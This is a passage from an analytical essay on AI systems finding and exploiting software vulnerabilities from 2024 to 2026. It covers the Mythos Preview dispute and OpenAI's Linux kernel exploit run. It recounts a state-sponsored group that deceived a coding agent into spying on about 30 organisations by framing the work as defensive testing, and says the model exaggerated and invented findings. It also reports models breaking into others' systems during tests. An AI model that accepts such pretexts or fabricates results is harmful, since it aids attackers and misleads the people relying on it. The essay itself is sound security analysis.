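| A1 | Advises a person, who takes every action | | |
| A2 | Carries out steps that a person specifies | January 2024 | January 2024 |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck | October 2024 | Only on a prepared test |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target with no human intervention | June 2025 | October 2025 |
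| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods | July 2026 | Not yet |

In early 2024, A2 systems did jobs such as writing the small programs a fuzzer needs or drafting a fix for a problem a scanner had flagged. Lbath and colleagues place Big Sleep among the first A3 agents. Heelan's experiment was probably closer to A2, because he chose the code, the type of flaw and the number of runs.

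A system reaches a level only if most of its results are correct, and the survey grades this accuracy separately. "Capable" means that more than half of the results are correct. "Expert" means that they are correct about as often as a human expert's, or about 90% of the time where nobody has measured experts. By May 2025 the A3 agent RepoAudit had reached the expert grade, as maintainers had confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs it reported.

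The June 2025 date for unattended discovery depends on including XBOW. A system's level is not lowered if a person checks its results afterwards, but XBOW's staff checked the reports before the companies saw them. Excluding XBOW would move the date to August 2025, when another agent confirmed 97% of the zero-days it had reported in Android apps, though two months make little difference to the history. The planted flaws in DARPA's final don't count towards the date because the survey treats them as a benchmark.

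Unattended patching followed in October 2025. By then Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Maintainers had also accepted an AI-written fix for the networking software Netty, and fixes that an agent had adapted for older versions of the Linux kernel. These fixes were progress, but few developers reported how many of their agents' patches had failed. The survey found no system that patched bugs unattended at an expert level before September 2026.

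The authors judged these dates from a very large and uneven literature, most of which AI agents read and scored for them. Two authors first scored 16 parts of the resulting map and agreed with the agents on 10. After they clarified the scoring rules and had the agents redo the work, they agreed on 15, though this second comparison was less independent than the first. A particular month could therefore be wrong, but many separate systems support the overall order, in which agents went from following prescribed steps to working unattended in under two years.

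### Warnings from practitioners

The 2018 Malicious Use report, written mostly by people who did not work in security, used a short story to illustrate its warning about bug finding. By 2025, people who found flaws or defended networks for a living were basing their warnings on working systems, and some gave dates for their predictions.

The British government's forecast also changed in May 2025, when the NCSC published a new assessment of the period to 2027. The agency expected that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective, and would further shorten the time between the publication of a flaw and the first attacks, which was already down to days. It also expected the gains to spread to more states and criminals, whereas in 2024 it had expected any limited gains in exploit development to go to attackers who were already capable. It foresaw a divide between organisations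 that kept up with these threats and a large number that did not. However, it thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part.

Over the eighteen months to early 2026, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, according to NCSC figures described in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A full attempt cost about £65. No public model had finished the exercise by March 2026, but by July the strongest were completing an attack on a simulated corporate network in six or seven attempts out of ten.

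In October 2025, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier gave a much stronger warning in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. They argued that AI agents were already hacking computers and were improving faster than most specialists, including themselves, had expected. Adkins was a senior security executive at Google, Evron ran an AI security company, and Schneier had been writing about the subject since before DARPA's first contest.

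They began their argument with the events of that summer. XBOW, Big Sleep and DARPA's contest had shown that agents could find vulnerabilities. Ukrainian investigators had found Russian malware that used a language model to generate its commands, and Anthropic had stopped a criminal who used Claude to steal data and write extortion demands. Free tools for automating attacks were also spreading.

Adkins and colleagues then argued that an agent would be dangerous if it were better than a human expert in any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and they expected agents eventually to be better in all four. Ordinary criminals could then buy what had been a rare skill. Attackers might look for new flaws in the middle of an operation, where they had previously needed months of preparation. Adkins and colleagues declared that defenders could no longer assume, as they long had, that they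 would have time to install a fix after a flaw became known.

The essay also described how defenders might respond, in four overlapping phases:

1. AI makes vulnerability researchers more productive and lets more people do the work.
2. Companies turn the researchers' tools into products and make the search a routine operation, which the essay calls "VulnOps".
3. Software developers build the search into their normal process, so that they find and repair flaws before release.
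4. Organisations find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for the vendor.

In the last phase, customers would change products they did not write, and it is unclear who would be responsible if a patch broke something. The authors called all four phases speculation.

The essay's claim about discovery had the best support, but it was overstated. The essay described the 54 planted flaws in DARPA's final as "new vulnerabilities", when the contest had found 18 real ones. It also credited XBOW with over 1,000 new vulnerabilities, but that was the number of reports, including duplicates and rejected ones. The evidence that criminals would gain more than defenders consisted of individual cases. On the time to install fixes, Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in when recorded attacks began, even in 2026. Schneier had predicted in 2021 that attackers would gain first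 and defenders in the long run. The new essay kept that order but presented the defenders' eventual gain as much less certain.

Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, objected to the word "sophistication". In his view, language models could not reason and merely carried out known attacks faster and in greater numbers. That description fits most of the criminal cases in the essay, but not the flaw in the Linux kernel's log-off code. Nobody had described that flaw before, and finding it required working out how several pieces of code behaved together.

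Vendors gave more specific warnings. In *The Chaos Phase*, XBOW predicted that over the next 24 months attackers would move faster than most defenders, with "an unprecedented spike in successful intrusions". The forecast is useful because it can be tested, but XBOW sells a product to companies that fear such attacks.

### Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The company detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators deceived the model into treating the work as defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. A small number of the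 break-ins succeeded.

The account had a large effect on public debate. Quartz reported that an Anthropic executive told a US House committee in December that the campaign was a proof of concept and that worries about AI hacking were no longer hypothetical. Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025), published the day before a hearing that month, described fully automated attacks as a prospect that had once been distant but now looked unavoidable.

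Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, cite independent analysts who said that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, but that the group's coordination of them and the amount it attempted were new. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, which slowed the attackers down because people had to check its work. Heelan had measured the same problem of precision. Woodward and Rogoyski add that AI developers under financial pressure have reasons to publicise how dangerous their models are. The estimate of 80 to 90% came from Anthropic, and a share of the work is hard to define, let alone check.

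Even if the account is entirely accurate, it is mainly evidence that AI would increase the number of attacks, because a few operators had been able to target some thirty organisations at once. It has little bearing on whether AI would find unknown flaws, since the AI-run campaigns that analysts had seen relied on familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords. It also does not show that unskilled people could do the same, because a state-sponsored group had built the software that directed the agent.

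## January to May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over it

In 2021 OpenAI's Codex was worse at finding vulnerabilities than rudimentary static analysis tools. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first time it had given a model that rating. Anthropic went further in April by not releasing its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. AI agents had already found unknown flaws on their own in 2025, so the dispute was over how much Mythos Preview added and how anyone outside Anthropic could tell.

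### OpenAI's "high" rating

The "high" rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for classifying the risks of new models. Goldman (2026) explained in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that the rating meant OpenAI believed the model could meaningfully enable real-world harm, especially if automated or used at scale. The framework forbids OpenAI to release a model rated "high" without safeguards.

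Paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary programming from launch. OpenAI delayed full access through its API, which would have let customers run the model automatically in bulk, and reserved the riskier security uses for vetted professionals. It also offered $10 million in credits to people building defences.

OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack, and called its approach precautionary. The rating is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do, but better evidence of how OpenAI's practice had changed since GPT-2. In 2019 the company withheld a whole model because of a judgment it admitted was uncertain, whereas in 2026 it followed a rule it had already written and restricted particular uses.

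### What practitioners expected in March

On 30 March, Thomas Ptacek, who had spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, published *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Ptacek, 2026). He predicted that within months a large share of important vulnerability research, maybe most of it, would consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days.

Ptacek argued that software had been safe partly because few people were good at breaking it, and they spent their time on the most valuable targets. Exploit developers learned obscure details of how browsers draw fonts because browser exploits were valuable. Hardly any of them studied routers, printers or the systems in regional hospitals. An AI agent doesn't get bored, has learned the documented types of flaw from its training data, and can test whether an attempt worked. Once expert attention is no longer scarce,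 attackers can aim at everything, including machines that someone must update in person. EFF had made the same point about thermostats in 2016.

Ptacek had expected a security agent to need fuzzers, code indexers and other specialised tools. He changed his mind after Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told him how the company had found 500 high-severity vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6, a model already on public sale. A short script gave the model the same prompt once for every source file, so that each run started in a different place, and the model then checked each report in a second pass. Ptacek put the success rate at almost 100%. The method also found flaws unrelated to memory, such as one in the database queries of Ghost, a popular publishing system.

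Ptacek spent a week asking veteran researchers about his forecast, and none disagreed with its direction. One expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even after flaws became easy to find. Another pointed out that researchers have never written down many of their techniques, so models might not learn them. Some were already running simple agent loops over their old targets and finding serious flaws they had missed.

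Other practitioners responded in public. Moore (2026), who created the Metasploit hacking tool, called the essay "a great writeup". Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*, thought Ptacek was right but had left out another major development. The Reformed Analyst, in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked*, found the argument incomplete because of how AI and security teams work. Ptacek chose whom to consult, so the views he recorded aren't a survey of the profession. But the people he consulted disagreed about how easy and how complete the change would be, whereas in 2021 specialists still disagreed about whether to expect one.

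The British government gave more attention to what defenders could gain. At the end of March the NCSC published a post written with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the post covered ways to use AI for defence, including making systems harder to attack. In April ministers wrote to business leaders about the threat. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* cites AISI's finding that the abilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The recommended precautions were still the same as those for traditional attacks.

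### Anthropic's account of 7 April

Eight days after Ptacek's essay, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a search much like the one Carlini had explained to Ptacek. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The agent looked for possible flaws in the code, ran the program to test them, and reported either a flaw with proof or nothing. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers gave each agent a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. A final agent discarded reports that were correct but trivial.

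The oldest flaw they described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. The flaw combined two mistakes that would each have seemed minor alone. The code didn't check one end of a range of numbers sent by the other computer, which was usually harmless. It also compared such numbers in a way that fails when they are very far apart, so the same number could count as both below one limit and above another. The program could then reach a branch of code that looked unreachable, and crash.

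Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. FFmpeg numbered the pieces of each video frame and used one special number to mean "nothing here yet". If a frame had abnormally many pieces, FFmpeg would eventually give that number to a real piece. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. None of those runs used the rare input that makes the line fail. Carlini and colleagues did not rate this flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

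They also gave costs, which Google and XBOW had not. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers pointed out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, but in several hundred attempts it had turned them into working exploits only twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. That figure counts successful attempts, not distinct flaws. Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws, and the exploits ran against the JavaScript engine on its own, without the browser's other defences.

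A second test separated finding bugs from exploiting them. The researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused on five levels. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. At the most serious level, where an attacker takes full control of the program, Opus 4.6 caused none and Mythos Preview caused ten.

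Carlini and colleagues described exploits for complete systems too. One combined four vulnerabilities to escape a web browser's protections and those of the operating system beneath it. Another used a flaw in the file-sharing service of the operating system FreeBSD to give a stranger full control of the machine. Ptacek had predicted exploits that broke through several layers of defence, but he had been talking to Anthropic, so his forecast was not independent. The model also found a way for a program inside a virtual machine to corrupt the host computer's memory, but could not turn that into a working exploit.

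Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. This was the most direct evidence until then that novices could use AI to find and exploit zero-days. But Anthropic did not report how many engineers tried or how often they failed, and its engineers know more about computers than most novices do.

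Anthropic could describe very few of its findings, because maintainers had yet to fix over 99% of them. For some of the rest, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents it was keeping secret. When it releases a document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic already had that document in April. The hashes guard against evidence invented later, but they couldn't help anyone judge the findings that spring.

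### Project Glasswing and the British test

Anthropic offered the model first to a group it called Project Glasswing. The group had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

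Carlini and colleagues compared language models with fuzzers, which also raised fears of helping attackers but later became standard defensive tools. They expected defenders to benefit more in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit more in the short term if laboratories released such models carelessly. Schneier had also predicted in 2021 that attackers would gain the advantage first and defenders later. Glasswing was an attempt to shorten the period of attackers' advantage by letting defenders search for vulnerabilities before anyone else could.

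The most important early test by an outside body was AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

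The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test also did not measure how well the model searched large codebases for unknown flaws, the subject of Anthropic's most striking claim.

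The usual benchmarks could not settle that claim either. Anthropic cited one of them, CyberGym, which tests whether a model can use descriptions of 1,507 old vulnerabilities to crash the affected programs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged that Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top of the scale. Like most of the Illinois experiments in 2024, CyberGym is little help in comparing how well models find unknown flaws.

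### The May update

On 22 May, Anthropic published results from the first weeks in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic gave more detailed figures for its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Vulnerabilities in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
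| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched, out of those 530 | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the assessments, and Anthropic did a small number. A precision of 90.6% is far above the 22% that Heelan measured for o3 a year earlier, although Heelan's setup gave o3 no tools for testing its findings.

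The model was less reliable at rating severity. In April Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. In the larger sample, which contained only flaws the model had rated high or critical, assessors gave almost a third of the real ones a lower rating. Anthropic allowed for this when it estimated that the search had already found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities, which is 62.4% of 6,202. The estimate assumes that the unchecked reports were as accurate as the checked ones, and Anthropic didn't say how it chose which to check first.

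Only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported were fixed. The company expected more patches, since most of the 90-day disclosure periods had not ended, and thought it had missed some fixes that developers had not announced. But it also acknowledged that progress was now limited by how fast people could check, report and patch bugs, rather than how fast anyone could find them. This conceded the fourth claim set out at the start, that repair would fall behind, at least for the time being.

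### Was AI bug finding already routine?

Vidoc Security Lab, which sells AI code scanning, thought the excitement over Mythos came late because AI was already finding vulnerabilities. Its *Reality Check on the Mythos Hype* describes a batch of previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel that its system had found in 14 days. With models from 2025, the company had also found a flaw in the hosting service Daytona that let customers into each other's workspaces. Another company, AISLE, had found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL since mid-2025, including all 12 in a single security release. The 500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic itself found with Opus 4.6 also support Vidoc's argument.

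The best-known test of Mythos Preview was on curl, a data-transfer tool used in a huge number of products. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, received a report of five findings from a Mythos Preview scan, and one of them was a low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI quotes him as saying he saw "no evidence" that the model was more advanced at finding issues than earlier tools.

New flaws were unusually hard to find in curl, because several other AI scanners had already searched it and its developers had fixed what the scanners found. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone paid to test systems by breaking into them), contrasts curl with Firefox, a much larger and more complicated program. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April. They had found 271 of these with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as they had found with Opus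 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox.

Epoch AI pointed out that even the Firefox figure doesn't show how much the model contributed. The partners had suddenly received up to $100 million to spend on searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. A fair comparison would run both models on the same code at the same cost. XBOW, which had early access, came closest to this. It judged Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at finding possible vulnerabilities, especially with source code, but thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most work.

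The evidence on exploits was much clearer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, and most of them test exploit building. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some critics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI traced part of the confusion to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one the partners used.

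Anthropic's own researchers also saw the danger in exploit development. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says they had been most concerned that the model could both turn vulnerabilities into the components of an exploit and combine those components into a complete attack. Vidoc agreed that the tedious middle part of exploit development was becoming cheap. The critics were largely right that AI bug finding was not new, but this was not a good reason to dismiss the model.

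### Could smaller models find the same bugs?

The most widely repeated objection came from AISLE, a company that finds and fixes software flaws using whichever models suit the task. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code containing the bugs Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Fort concluded that the advantage in this work lies in the system around the model.

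Many people who cited the test overlooked what Fort had given the models. He had isolated the flawed function, added some background, and told the models reading the OpenBSD code to consider how it compared numbers when they wrapped around, which was central to the flaw. Even so, only one of the eight models fully explained the OpenBSD bug. Fort said the models had not searched whole codebases, though later tests came closer to that.

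| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE, first test | The flawed function, with background or a hint | FreeBSD flaw recognised by 8 of 8 models; OpenBSD flaw fully explained by 1 of 8 |
| Semgrep, a code-scanning company | The right file, tools and a general request | Both flaws missed by Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and others |
| AISLE, second test | The right file, in a scanner built for the purpose | FreeBSD flaw found in 13 of 18 runs by six models |
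| clearbluejar | About 50 files, in AISLE's scanner | FreeBSD flaw missed at first by two models, found in most repeat runs |
| AISLE, kernel scan | About 35,000 FreeBSD files | Hundreds of candidates, with some new bugs among the top 30 to 40 |

The kernel scan is the best evidence for AISLE. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that sends every file to GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, and then has the model check its own findings. The program found a memory error that had been in FreeBSD's networking code for about 26 years. The whole weekend's work, including the other tests, cost under $100. FreeBSD's developers were still deciding how serious the error was. Fort's reported results did not include the OpenBSD flaw.

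Semgrep's result, described in the penetration tester's review, seems to contradict AISLE's second test, in which GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. The most likely explanation is that the harnesses differed. AISLE's instructions walk the model through common types of memory error, while Semgrep made only a general request. That supports Fort's view that the system matters a great deal. It also suggests that Mythos Preview needed less help, because Anthropic's request was as general as Semgrep's.

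In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on the part of FreeBSD that contained the flaw, using two open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first. On repeat runs, one found it 17 times out of 17, and the other's finding survived the scanner's checks in 11 of 14 tries. False findings were the greater problem. In one run the scanner reported 30 findings, and clearbluejar checked them all against the source code and found that 29 were false and the other was a different bug. Adding a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code cut the 30 findings to five.

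Small models could therefore find at least the simpler of Anthropic's showcase flaws in a realistic search, if somebody built a good system and sorted the results. None of these experiments produced an exploit. Fort asked models for ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got some plausible plans, but didn't test them, and he accepted that Mythos Preview might really differ in its ability to invent such an attack. Restricting access to Mythos Preview could therefore delay cheap exploits, but not the discovery of many of the flaws they would use.

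### False positives

Within two days, a reader exposed a weakness in AISLE's first test by giving one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code, and they raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs, compared with only one in 18 for the full scanner.

Larger models had the same fault when they judged code without running it. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on 150 functions, about half of them vulnerable. The models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the safe ones. The researchers work for a company that builds specialised security models, and its own model had the lowest rate, 9.7%. They also asked to test Mythos Preview but were unable to.

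These rates are not the opposite of Anthropic's 90.6%, because they measure different things. Dahiya and colleagues measured the share of safe functions that a model flags, and Anthropic measured precision, which also depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If a model detects a share r of the vulnerable functions and flags a share f of the safe ones, and a share p of all functions are vulnerable, then

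precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

On a sample in which half the functions were vulnerable, Claude Opus 4.7 detected 91% of the vulnerable functions and flagged 36% of the safe ones, for a precision of 73%. If only one function in 100 were vulnerable, as might be true of an ordinary program, its precision would be 2.5%. To raise that to Anthropic's figure, a later check would have to reject about 99.7% of the false alarms without losing any correct reports.

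A tool can confirm memory errors automatically. Anthropic's agents ran each program with a memory checker and dropped any suspected flaw that triggered no error. Carlini and colleagues had not yet had a false positive in FFmpeg, and Firefox's developers had confirmed all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported to them. But no general tool can tell whether a program has shown a customer the wrong records, so precision on logic flaws could be much lower. Anthropic did not break down its 90.6% figure by type of flaw.

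In their April essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie had asked for the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. The May figure met this request only in part, because it covered reports that had already passed the model's own checks. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a vulnerability-data company, counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public record and even more that were withdrawn or duplicates. It doubted the claimed precision, by then 91.4%. The doubt is reasonable but not conclusive, because duplicates are usually real flaws, as XBOW's were on HackerOne.

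### Marketing, and the memory of GPT-2

Stenberg called Mythos Preview "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". A reader of Schneier's blog, John Michael Thomas, agreed that the model was an advance but thought the claim that it was too dangerous to release was hype, "just like OpenAI's nearly identical claim about GPT-2".

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced a danger, withheld the model and much of the evidence, and gained a great deal of attention. Crootof's "pretext problem" applied to Anthropic as much as it had to OpenAI.

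Anthropic had much stronger evidence for its warning than OpenAI had in 2019, so the claims were not nearly identical. OpenAI feared misuse that nobody had yet seen. Anthropic could point to flaws that OpenBSD's and FFmpeg's developers had confirmed and fixed. A government institute had also tested the model, and outside firms had checked over a thousand of its reports. Thomas was right that a laboratory's warning should not be taken on trust, and outsiders still didn't have enough evidence to judge the decision to withhold the model.

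Schneier grew more critical. In April he and Lie described the restricted release as the kind of responsible disclosure researchers had long wanted and saw holding the model back as a sign of seriousness, though they complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". By June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it "fishy" that so few of the flaws had patches. The post gave no measurements for the comparison, and one reader replied that without the missing data Schneier couldn't rule out that Mythos was better, either. XBOW's test is evidence against his claim, although Epoch AI also considered the size of any gain in bug finding unclear.

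Nearly everyone in the dispute had a stake in it. Anthropic was selling a model, and AISLE, Vidoc and Dahiya's company sold alternatives. Schneier had cited AISLE's research against Anthropic, and the penetration tester who reviewed the evidence noted that, judging from LinkedIn, Schneier apparently advised AISLE. The most useful evidence came from tests that others could repeat, such as clearbluejar's, and from results that went against the interests of the people reporting them, such as the 12 false alarms that AISLE added to its post.

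### Do attackers need more exploits?

Joshua Saxe, a co-author of Meta's CyberSecEval 2, accepted that AI was getting better at finding vulnerabilities but doubted that attacks would increase to match. He argued in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want, and that most already succeed with phishing, stolen passwords and published flaws. He compared the new warnings with earlier ones about convincing chatbots, cloned voices and fake videos, which criminals had adopted only gradually even though they had become cheap and needed no special skill. He expected criminals to adopt new exploits even more slowly, because using one against a real target takes more skill.

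A reader replied that fraud had surged. Reported losses in the FBI's internet crime data rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, an average of about 38% a year. The rise began before convincing chatbots were widely available, and the figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused, but they make it harder to say that nothing much happened.

Ptacek's argument about neglected targets is a more serious challenge to Saxe. If exploits for hospital equipment or office routers come to take almost no effort to produce, attackers' easiest way to reach their goals may change, and by Saxe's own reasoning they would switch to it. Saxe left room for this by asking which groups of attackers a lack of exploits was holding back. States and organised ransomware gangs are more likely candidates than ordinary fraudsters. His essay gives a good reason not to infer a surge in attacks from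 a surge in discovered bugs, but it can't rule out a surge in attacks.

### Software outside the partnership

Schneier and Lie raised a different problem with Glasswing. Language models do best on material like their training data, and Anthropic's partners mostly make software that resembles it, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular web tools. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' software resemble it less. The model alone might do poorly on them, but an attacker who knew the field could supply the missing expertise. They argued that about 50 organisations could not replace the expertise of a whole research community, and that a private company was deciding whose systems to protect first. They wanted funded access for academics and specialists, independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures.

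Nobody had shown that Mythos Preview was weaker on specialised systems. It failed to complete AISI's exercise on a simulated industrial plant, but it got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers, so the result showed little about its ability with industrial controls. According to Epoch AI, the partners' version later completed the same exercise in three of ten attempts. One of Schneier's readers doubted that such an advanced model was necessary, since medical and industrial software is often so insecure that much simpler methods work.

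Another reader pointed out that wider access carries a risk the essay ignored, because every professor who shares the model with graduate students creates another chance of misuse. Glasswing's defenders could add that it made sense to start with software that billions of people use. But Glasswing's benefits depended on organisations that could run the model, judge its reports and send out fixes quickly. A hospital with old equipment and no security researchers could do none of these things, and Anthropic expected other companies to have similarly capable models soon.

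## June to December 2026, the spread of the capability and the argument over restricting it

In May, Anthropic warned that adversaries might match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026). Less than five months later, on 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that such models "have now arrived", and described a Chinese one that anyone could download. By then the US government had restricted exports of Anthropic's best models, and several AI companies had admitted that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

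### From 24 kernel exploits to 948

In June OpenAI announced a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software with Trail of Bits, which had come second in DARPA's AI contest. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, had searched the Linux kernel and built 24 local privilege escalation exploits. Such an exploit lets someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Attackers who get into a machine by other means often need one.

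In November OpenAI announced 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, with confirmed exploits for gaining root privileges. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run of an automatic system that handed the work from one group of agents to the next. The numbers in the table come partly from a Russian report on the work, OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

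| Stage | What the agents did | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Chose the parts of the kernel most worth searching | 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the code |
| Analysis | Read those parts and flagged suspicious logic | Candidate flaws |
| Validation | Tried to trigger each candidate in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced vulnerabilities |
| Exploitation | Tried to build exploits that worked against standard defences | 948 privilege escalations and 291 information leaks |
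| Patching | Drafted fixes | Candidate patches for people to review |

The scouts saved money by ruling out 93% of the kernel before any agent read it closely. Validation dealt with the false positives, which had made Heelan's 2025 experiment laborious because a person had to read every report. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, notes that the exploit agents had to get past defences such as KASLR, which loads the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where to find it.

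The model use cost $1.2 million, so each exploitable flaw cost

$1,200,000 / 948 ≈ $1,270.

*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost of each OpenAI exploit at $1,280, probably based on a less rounded total. According to OpenNET, hacking contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for one exploit of this type, about 16 to 55 times as much.

That comparison is too generous. OpenAI checked the exploits on ordinary versions of Linux, and only 21 of the 948 worked in the setup for Google's kernelCTF contest, where the kernel has extra protection and exposes less of its code. Counting only those 21, each exploit cost about $57,000, which is within the normal range of prizes. But OpenAI was not targeting Google's setup, and a search limited to the code an attacker can reach there would presumably have cost less per exploit. Finding 21 is still impressive, because all the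 contest's entrants together had demonstrated 26 privilege escalations in 2026.

The growth from 24 to 948 also does not measure how much the model improved. In June OpenAI had identified hundreds of kernel issues but counted only those for which it had generated an exploit automatically, and it did not state the search's budget. Accounts of the November run disagree about which models were used. OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, while Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) credits the new GPT-6 Cyber and adds that the system used at least ten previously unknown exploitation techniques. In March some of the veterans Ptacek consulted had doubted that models would learn techniques researchers had never written down, but a model can get around that problem by inventing new ones.

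### Whether the patches work

OpenAI's figure includes patches, which are harder to check than exploits. An exploit either gives the attacker control or doesn't, but a patch that stops it may leave another route to the same flaw open or break something else.

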